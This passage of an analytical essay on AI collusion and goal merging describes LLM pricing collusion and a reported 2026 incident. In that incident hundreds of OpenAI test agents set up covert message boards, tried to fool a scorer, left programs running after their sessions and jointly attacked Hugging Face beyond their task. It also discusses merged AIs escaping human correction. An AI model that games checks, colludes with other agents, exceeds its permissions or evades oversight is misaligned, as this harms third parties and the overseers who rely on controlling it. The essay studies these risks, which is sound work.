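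Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, also in 2024, avoided the problem of slow learning by using language models instead of Q-learning programs. They told agents based on GPT-4 to set prices to maximise long-run profit, and gave each a record of past prices and its own notes. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Some agents wrote in their notes that avoiding a price war was a reason not to undercut.

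A language model's training text already describes how costly price wars are, so the model doesn't need to learn this by trial and error. Two firms that use the same model also get the same assessment of the situation. Shared training can therefore partly replace the hundreds of thousands of rounds through which Calvano's programs learned to coordinate, and the July 2026 incident suggests that its effect extends beyond prices.

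### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent was told to break into a test program through one named weakness and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account.

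All the agents could download software from the same internal store. On 8 July some of them discovered they could also leave messages there. One agent, which had concluded after seven hours that its task was impossible, posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

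Many of these agents had the same problem. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its test programs can't be broken into in the intended way, though they hadn't meant to include impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking in. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got each code and reject shortcuts. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

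The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there of how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check they feared, so an agent could have passed by submitting the code it already had. Copies of a model that read the same paper tend to misread it in the same way, and adding more agents did not correct the error.

### How the agents divided the work

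One agent became an early coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. METR followed 30 agents chosen at random, and 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents later took over directing the attack and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

The coordinator also appointed recruiters. Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of completing its own task, so the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one kind of experiment, an agent left behind a small program that would report on the scorer after the agent had finished. An agent working alone would have learned nothing from this, because it stopped running as soon as it submitted its answer. METR believes the group reached several milestones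 that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

The agents invented ways to organise themselves as they worked. They used HOLD and VETO to stop others interfering with shared equipment, and set up personal mailboxes when the main board became too crowded. These conventions didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied.

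The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they joined because they expected the group's research to be useful to all of them and were generally inclined to help their "peers". METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them joined. At least one agent refused because it reasoned that the activity was malicious.

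METR warns that its account may exaggerate how well the agents cooperated. The records were so long that its investigators relied on other AI agents to read and summarise them. The agents under investigation never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, probably because something external shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

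### Shared training and a shared task

The agents on the message board had unusually good reasons to cooperate. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success took nothing from another's. Helping also required only a little time from most of them. In the pricing game, by contrast, a player earns more in the short term by undercutting a cooperative rival.

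Similar training probably also made cooperation easier. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense, and METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. People who think alike often arrive at the same solution, and these agents were far more alike than any two people. Two of them introduced mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second copying the first.

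The agents may have learned to cooperate in training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken a request from another agent as an instruction. METR didn't investigate this possibility. If it is right, the agents were following a habit from their training, even though nobody told them to cooperate on this occasion.

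Some evidence suggests that the behaviour began before the test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, dates it to May, more than two months before the attack. Researchers also told METR that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least then. METR mentions similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the tendency isn't limited to one developer. But in each case the agents had noticed others like themselves, so the evidence doesn't show whether an OpenAI agent would cooperate with a rival company's agent.

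The numbers also leave out agents that never took part, because METR examined only the 1,200 or so, out of tens of thousands, that had used the board. Many of the others probably never found it, and some had tasks they could solve. Those that did take part had an impossible task and could see many copies of themselves. These conditions seem to have been a stronger prompt to coordinate than the directory of colleagues that agents in Shekkizhar's tests often left unused.

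### Is collusion fragile?

Drexler proposed having AI systems check each other, which works only if the systems don't collude. He thought collusion is "fragile and easily disrupted" even among systems far more capable than people, particularly when the systems differ in their origins, aims and information.

Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of reporting a plot to the people in charge, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A large conspiracy among varied systems should therefore be very hard to keep secret. But if the agents are copies that respond to the same facts in the same way, their choices are not independent. If they all make the same choice, the chance of a report is still 1%, however many agents there are.

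The July agents met almost none of Drexler's conditions. Nearly all were copies of one model, they had the same kind of task, and they could all read the same board. He would therefore have predicted their cooperation, and it is little evidence of how a group of varied systems would behave. It is more informative about whether people will keep to his conditions, because running thousands of copies of one model is the cheapest and most convenient way to use AI agents, and varied systems would take deliberate effort.

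METR faced this problem when it investigated two models, because its analysis agents were copies of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had made a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second copy to review the case, and it said the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that either was lying, but a checker with different training might have been less charitable.

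The pricing experiments test Drexler's conditions more directly. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs with new partners, the programs at first lost most of their extra profit, which supports his point about origins. The gain also fell when demand changed unpredictably, so information matters too. Calvano and colleagues expect that a price cut would be even harder to interpret if a program couldn't distinguish undercutting by its rival from a fall in the rival's costs.

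Differences in aims did less to prevent coordination. Each program worked only for its own firm, and a firm that undercut the other gained partly at its expense. The programs coordinated anyway, because both firms earned more when prices were high. So giving two systems separate goals isn't enough for Drexler's purposes. A system that checks another must do better by exposing a fault than by staying quiet, even over many rounds.

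Both cases also suggest that coordination can be easy to disrupt but quick to return. The re-paired programs recovered most of their lost profit in a fraction of the time it had first taken. Shortly before the attack, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in an earlier copy of the software store, and on 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI paused some tests and switched to a new store, which erased the old messages. The first agents in METR's records started running on the evening of 7 July, and within 20 hours some had found a way to communicate again.

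An agent that can run programs for days has many more ways to open a channel its developers didn't provide than the question-answering systems Drexler was mainly discussing. Separation is still a sensible precaution, but OpenAI had intended these agents to be separate, and it would have to keep checking that they were. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the monitoring used for those products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

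### Coordinating without becoming one system

The two pricing programs remained separate. Each kept its own table, and the coordination depended on how the two tables happened to fit together. The programs gained no ability beyond setting prices. A company that bought both firms could replace the programs with one that maximised the firms' joint profit. The new program would not need punishments, because neither half of the company could gain at the other's expense.

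The July agents behaved much more like a single system, sharing discoveries, dividing tasks and taking risks for each other. But they also had problems that a single system wouldn't have. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Others then began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove that orders to stop or go ahead came from them. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose. Some agents also made bargains, such as offering to watch over another's files in return for the same.

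The agents also still considered their own tasks. The agent that first suggested leaving a program behind to report on the scorer prepared an ambitious version itself. As its budget ran out, it estimated that the experiment would teach the group little and might well ruin its own result, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting its answer. Other agents had taken the same risk and described it as altruistic, so the group had no single rule for weighing one agent's score against everyone's. To remove such conflicts permanently, agents would have to agree on a common goal, which sharing a message board does not require.

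## Agents that would merge their goals

Two companies that want to work together can trade with each other or merge. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) argued that AIs with different goals would face the same choice and would have much better reasons to merge than companies do. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, posted the argument to a mailing list about superhuman AI. It is the strongest case that AIs would choose to become one system.

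### Why companies buy some work and do the rest themselves

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist, even if prices coordinate an economy, because using a market has costs of its own. A furniture maker could buy each table leg and each hour of sanding from whoever offered the best price that day, but it would have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. One long contract would save some of that effort, except that the furniture maker doesn't know in January which legs it will need in June. It can instead hire a carpenter who agrees, within limits, to make whatever the company asks for. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, bargaining and enforcing the agreement.

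Coase then had to explain why one enormous company doesn't do everything. He thought organising each extra task costs more as a company grows, and that managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Both problems tend to get worse when the work is varied or spread over a large area. A company therefore grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it. Suppose buying a part adds 2 euros in transaction costs. The company should make the part itself if managing the work adds 1 euro, but buy it once the company has taken on so much that managing another task adds 3 euros.

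Organising people is expensive partly because they have aims of their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) developed the concept of agency costs to describe this. According to TheoryHub's online entry *agency costs*, the paper defines them as the sum of what an owner spends on monitoring, what a manager spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains because their interests still differ. If the owner pays an auditor €20,000 a year, the manager spends €5,000 on insurance against her own misconduct, and she still wastes €10,000 on an office car, the agency costs are €35,000. A company that buys its supplier no longer has to haggle over prices, but it has to pay agency costs every year.

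### Dai's proposal

AIs that traded with each other would have transaction costs too. Dai lists bargaining, enforcing contracts and the opportunities both sides miss because each has private information. Suppose an AI makes a component at a cost of 4. Half of its customers value the component at 10 and half at 6, but it can't tell them apart, because every customer gains by claiming the lower figure. If it charges 10, half buy and it earns an average of 3 per customer. If it charges 6, they all buy and it earns only 2. So it charges 10, and half the customers go without a component worth more to them than it costs to make.

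In a merger, two AIs would build a third and transfer all their information and property to it. The third AI would try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions,

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the original utility functions and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The component would then go to every customer inside the merged system who valued it at more than 4, since nobody would have a reason to hide the figure.

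Unlike a merged company, the third AI would have no managers with aims of their own, so Dai expected no lasting agency costs. The original AIs would only have to check, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. He thought this would be much easier than checking what program an existing AI was running, because both sides could watch every step of building the new AI, while an existing AI could show its partner a false copy of its program.

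Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that couldn't merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. He noted that this process might stop when two large groups remained, because no outsider would be left to check them.

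Drexler's denial that many agents act as one doesn't rule out agents merging their goals. He was right that there is no standard way to add up several agents' utilities, but agents that wanted to merge could negotiate one.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two agents compete for 100 units of a resource, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units. Then 25 units are worth 5 and 100 units are worth 10, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the agents fought, each would have an even chance of winning, but the fight would destroy 30 units and leave 70 for the winner.

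Fighting is worth 0.5 × √70, or 4.18, to each agent. An equal split is worth √50, or 7.07. A guaranteed 17.5 units is worth the same as a fight, because √17.5 is also 4.18. Both agents are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than 17.5 units than with fighting.

Many splits meet that condition, and the weights decide between them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the third AI chooses the first agent's share, *x*, to maximise

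0.6√*x* + 0.4√(100 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a tiny amount from one agent to the other leaves the total unchanged. This happens when √*x* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times √(100 − *x*). Squaring both sides shows that the first agent gets 2.25 times as many units as the second, or about 69 to 31.

| Weights | Units for each agent | Value to each agent | Would both rather merge than fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
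| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 7.07 and 7.07 | Yes |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 69 and 31 | 8.32 and 5.55 | Yes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 84 and 16 | 9.19 and 3.94 | No, the second agent would fight |

The weights are meaningful only if the agents also agree on a scale for their utilities. If the second agent doubled all its scores, it would make the same choices, because its options would keep the same ranking. But the third AI would now maximise 0.6√*x* + 0.8√(100 − *x*), which gives the first agent 36 units and the second 64. To agree on 60–40 weights, the agents have to compare how much each cares, and their behaviour alone doesn't determine that comparison.

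An agent could also gain by bluffing. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that negotiators may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. In the example, an agent that convinced its rival that it had an 80% chance of winning could credibly refuse any offer below 44.8 units, because it would seem to value a fight at 0.8 × √70. With even chances, it could credibly refuse only offers below 17.5 units. Building a third AI would not prevent this, because the agents would bluff before building it.

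### When every unit is worth the same

The method fails if the agents value each extra unit as much as the last, as a machine might if it only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the third AI would maximise 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*), which is 40 + 0.2*x*. This rises with *x*, so the first agent gets all 100 units. The second gets nothing, although a fight would have been worth 35 to it. With equal weights, every split scores 50, so the third AI has no reason to choose one over another. No pair of weights makes it prefer a split of 60 and 40.

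One proposed remedy is to choose the weights at random. The agents could agree on a 60% chance that the first agent gets the larger weight and a 40% chance that the second does. Whichever agent got the larger weight would receive all 100 units, so the first could expect 60 units on average and the second 40, and both would prefer that to fighting. Neither would mind the risk, because a 60% chance of 100 units is worth as much to such an agent as 60 units. In his proofs, Critch similarly lets the machine pick one of several plans at random before it starts and then keep to it.

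The draw does create an enforcement problem. The loser can expect nothing from the agreement and 35 from a fight, so it would break the agreement if it still could. To prevent this, both agents would have to hand over their resources before the draw.

Critch also suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the last. For instance, the agents could subtract a thousandth of the square of each share, so that 50 units count as 47.5. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would then give them 59 and 41 units, with no gamble.

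### When the agents disagree about the facts

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known justification for using a weighted sum. Suppose that a group and each of its members make consistent choices, in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. Harsanyi proved, with one further technical assumption, that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

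Both main assumptions are hard to reject. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining people's values in an AI, calls it a little ridiculous to claim that a group doesn't prefer an option that all its members prefer. A weighted sum also avoids the circular preferences of the three booking services that voted on a bus, a train and a plane, because it gives each option a single total. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

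It also leaves out disagreements about facts, which Critch shows can make fixed weights a bad deal for everyone. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They disagree about what the robot's camera will show. Alice is 90% sure that it will show a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one.

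If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that keeps the same weights whatever it sees can't carry it out. Critch proves that with any such robot, at least one of them expects less than they would from the bet.

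To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what the robot has just seen, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which the robot rescales to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20.

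Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose two agents merge with equal weights, and then 20 events occur, each of which the first agent had given a 60% chance and the second a 50% chance. Each event increases the first agent's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1.2. After all 20, it is 38 times as large, so the first agent's wishes have about 97% of the weight. The second agent has lost nearly all its influence because its predictions were slightly worse, even though the merger was worth agreeing to by its own beliefs. If both agents have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

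Dai had noticed the problem of different beliefs in 2008. In a note for "nit-picking decision theorists", he proposed that the third AI should average the original AIs' initial beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, a robot built this way would give red a 50% chance. But the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to anyone, so the robot would always cut it in half. Alice and Bob would each get 20 and, by their own estimates, give up 7.

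The case for the average is that, whatever the true chance of red, the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined expected value of 30, while cutting the cake in half gives them 40. The bet looks good to both only because at least one of them is wrong about that chance. But Dai's argument is about voluntary mergers, and agents decide whether to join based on what they believe at the time, so Critch's version is a better guide to what they would agree to. It produces a less unified mind than Dai envisioned, because the third AI has to keep both sets of beliefs and judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs.

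Critch assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Capable agents might treat disagreement as a sign that the other knows something they don't, and exchange evidence before merging. Critch suggests that an agent might give up some of its weight for information. The more the agents learned from each other, the less the weights would shift later.

### Copies instead of mergers

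Dai returned to the subject in two posts in 2019. In the first, he argued that AIs able to merge could coordinate much more easily than people can, and so wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. People then couldn't count on such laws to protect them too. The second post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), described a way to get much of the same benefit without merging goals.

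As a group of people grows, its coordination costs rise faster than its size, partly because the number of pairs who might disagree also rises faster. Dai thought this stops companies from growing indefinitely. If all of a company's workers were copies of one AGI that did what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear, because copies with the same values could ask each other for private information and get honest answers. Considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thought some countries might try this, which would put pressure on the others. But he recalled that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

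Copying is usually an easier way for an agent to expand than merging, because it requires no bargaining over weights and no comparison of utilities. *AGIs as collectives* argues that anyone who trains one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times. An agent with enough hardware could likewise gain labour by copying itself instead of sharing its future with a partner. Merging would still make sense if the partner had something that copying can't supply, such as land, computing power or the ability to start a war.

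In a discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that conflicting aims cause most of the trouble in large companies. In his experience, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand, a problem that copies of an AGI would also have. Dai replied that the divisions of such a company could work almost like separate businesses, with a chief executive who looked for occasional gains from coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were the larger problem, but still expected competition law and voters to limit how far companies could merge.

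Shah also suggested that Drexler's services would have agency costs, because developers optimise each one for its own task. Dai therefore expected competition to replace the services with a single AGI. The argument is weaker for simple services than for human employees, since a translation program has no career to advance or reason to leak secrets. Some agency costs would remain where training rewards the wrong thing. For example, a translation program trained on readers' ratings might produce a fluent but unreliable translation of a sentence it couldn't interpret. But a general model can have the same fault, and copying the model would spread the fault to every job.

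Copies of one model don't necessarily have the same goal, either. At least one of the copies that attacked Hugging Face put its own task ahead of the group's research. Dai's argument applies only if the copies all work for the same person or purpose. Whether they do depends on their instructions and training as well as their weights.

### Goals that nobody can read

Merging goals by weighted average requires utility functions, and current AI systems don't have explicit ones. A language-model agent's aims depend on its training and instructions, and nobody can look in its weights and find a rule that scores outcomes. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks isn't a substitute, since it usually ruins them. Dai had argued before 2008 that intelligence isn't just the pursuit of a fixed goal. He answered that an AI might first settle its other questions, such as philosophical ones,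 and that its remaining aims would then work like a utility function. This is speculative, and it delays the merger until an unknown date.

In 2019 Dai added that AIs wouldn't have to write their goals down as formulas. If two AIs could each find the part of their network that scores outcomes, they could train a new system to maximise a weighted average of the two scores. Some AIs might not have a separable part, but he expected those that did to gain an advantage by merging. They would benefit overall only if having separable goals didn't make them much less capable in other ways.

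Even two agents that knew their own goals would have to verify the goals of the third AI. Dai treated this as a one-off check during construction. Watching the construction might be enough for a program that people write line by line, but an observer can watch every step of a neural network's training and still not know what the finished system will pursue. Checking its goals would require solving the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

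The earlier example shows how reliable the check would have to be. Suppose the third AI might turn out to have a different goal and leave both agents with nothing. An equal merger is worth 7.07 if it works and a fight is worth 4.18, so merging is better than fighting if the chance of failure is below about 41%. But if the agents could also divide the units by an ordinary agreement, and negotiating and enforcing it used up 5 units, each would get 47.5 units, worth 6.89. Merging would then be the best option only if the chance of failure were below 2.5%.

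If the agents can't verify what they have built, agency costs return. The third AI is then like a manager whose aims they can't be sure of, and they have already given it everything they could have used to control it.

### AIs that people can correct

An AI that accepts human correction may be unable to merge. If a company can shut down its AI or change the AI's goals at any time, a potential partner can't rely on the AI's promises, because the company could cancel them. If the company keeps this power over the merged AI, it can change the weights the two AIs agreed to give their goals. If it loses this power, the merger has removed the safeguard that made its AI acceptable.

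Dai concluded in 2019 that safety methods of this kind could make an AI less competitive. An AI that nobody can correct could merge with others like it and gain from the cooperation, while a correctable one would have to keep trading. He therefore thought a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive had to preserve the AI's ability to coordinate.

His second post partly answers this. A thousand copies of a correctable AI that all work for one company can coordinate easily, and the company can still correct all of them. Two companies that want the benefits of merging their AIs can also merge with each other and decide together which model to keep. The disadvantage should therefore be greatest where the owners can't or won't merge, as with rival countries.

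### A negotiated successor

In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. Neither AI shares its government's aims. The public believes that Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it combines the two AIs' own goals and later kills nearly everyone.

According to the scenario, designing an AI to carry out a compromise is "impossible today" but would be easy once people or AIs have solved alignment. Replacing the old AIs would still be difficult, because each side would have to check that the other was really making the change. Breaking the deal would also be risky. A side that did so when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the new AI running on 30% of its own computers, as well as all of its opponent's forces.

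The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different hypothetical agreement. Three AIs divide up the universe beyond Earth, with one taking 50% and the others 25% each, and build a new AI to enforce the division. They keep their own goals and part ways. This is still trade, but the new AI removes much of the difficulty of enforcement that was supposed to make merging attractive. The three AIs still have to verify the new AI, and they are fairly certain, but not entirely confident, that they have given it the right goals. Both stories are illustrations, not evidence, but the second suggests that the technology needed for a merger would also make it easier to trade without merging.

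### What an agent would need

An agent has a reason to merge only if its aims extend beyond its present task. Negotiating and building a successor takes time and resources, and the benefits come later. An agent that aims only to finish today's report has no use for a successor that will serve its interests next year, unless the successor helps finish the report.

The merger must also offer a gain that the agent can't get in another way with fewer resources. In the example of the 100 units, trading that uses up 5 units already gives each agent about 97% of the value of a perfect merger. Better contracts and the option of making copies both reduce what a merger could add. Agents therefore have the strongest reason to merge when they have no other way to enforce a valuable agreement.

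The agent needs a way to verify that the successor will have the agreed goal and that its partner isn't keeping anything back. A software agent might be able to hide a copy of itself on another computer, so seeing the original shut down would prove little.

Finally, to carry out the deal, the agent must control the resources it promises and be able to build the successor and put it in charge. An agent that works for a company usually owns nothing, so it would have to persuade the company to agree or take what it needed without permission.

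A typical narrow system, such as the chess player's translator, has no lasting aims to merge. The pricing programs in Calvano's experiments come closer to being agents that would merge their goals, because they learned to pursue profit over many rounds and a merger could have raised their profits further. But neither program could represent a merger, let alone propose one.

A travel agent built on a language model is a harder case. Its user might tell it to keep her travel costs low for years, and it could understand a proposal to merge with the coaching agent. It would still have little reason to accept, because negotiating over a train ticket takes almost no effort, and the user can give both agents a common score whenever she likes. To carry out the merger on its own, it would have to estimate what the coaching agent would do without a deal, design a successor, check the successor's goals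 and control the computers that run it. A system that could do all that would have far more general ability than booking trains requires.
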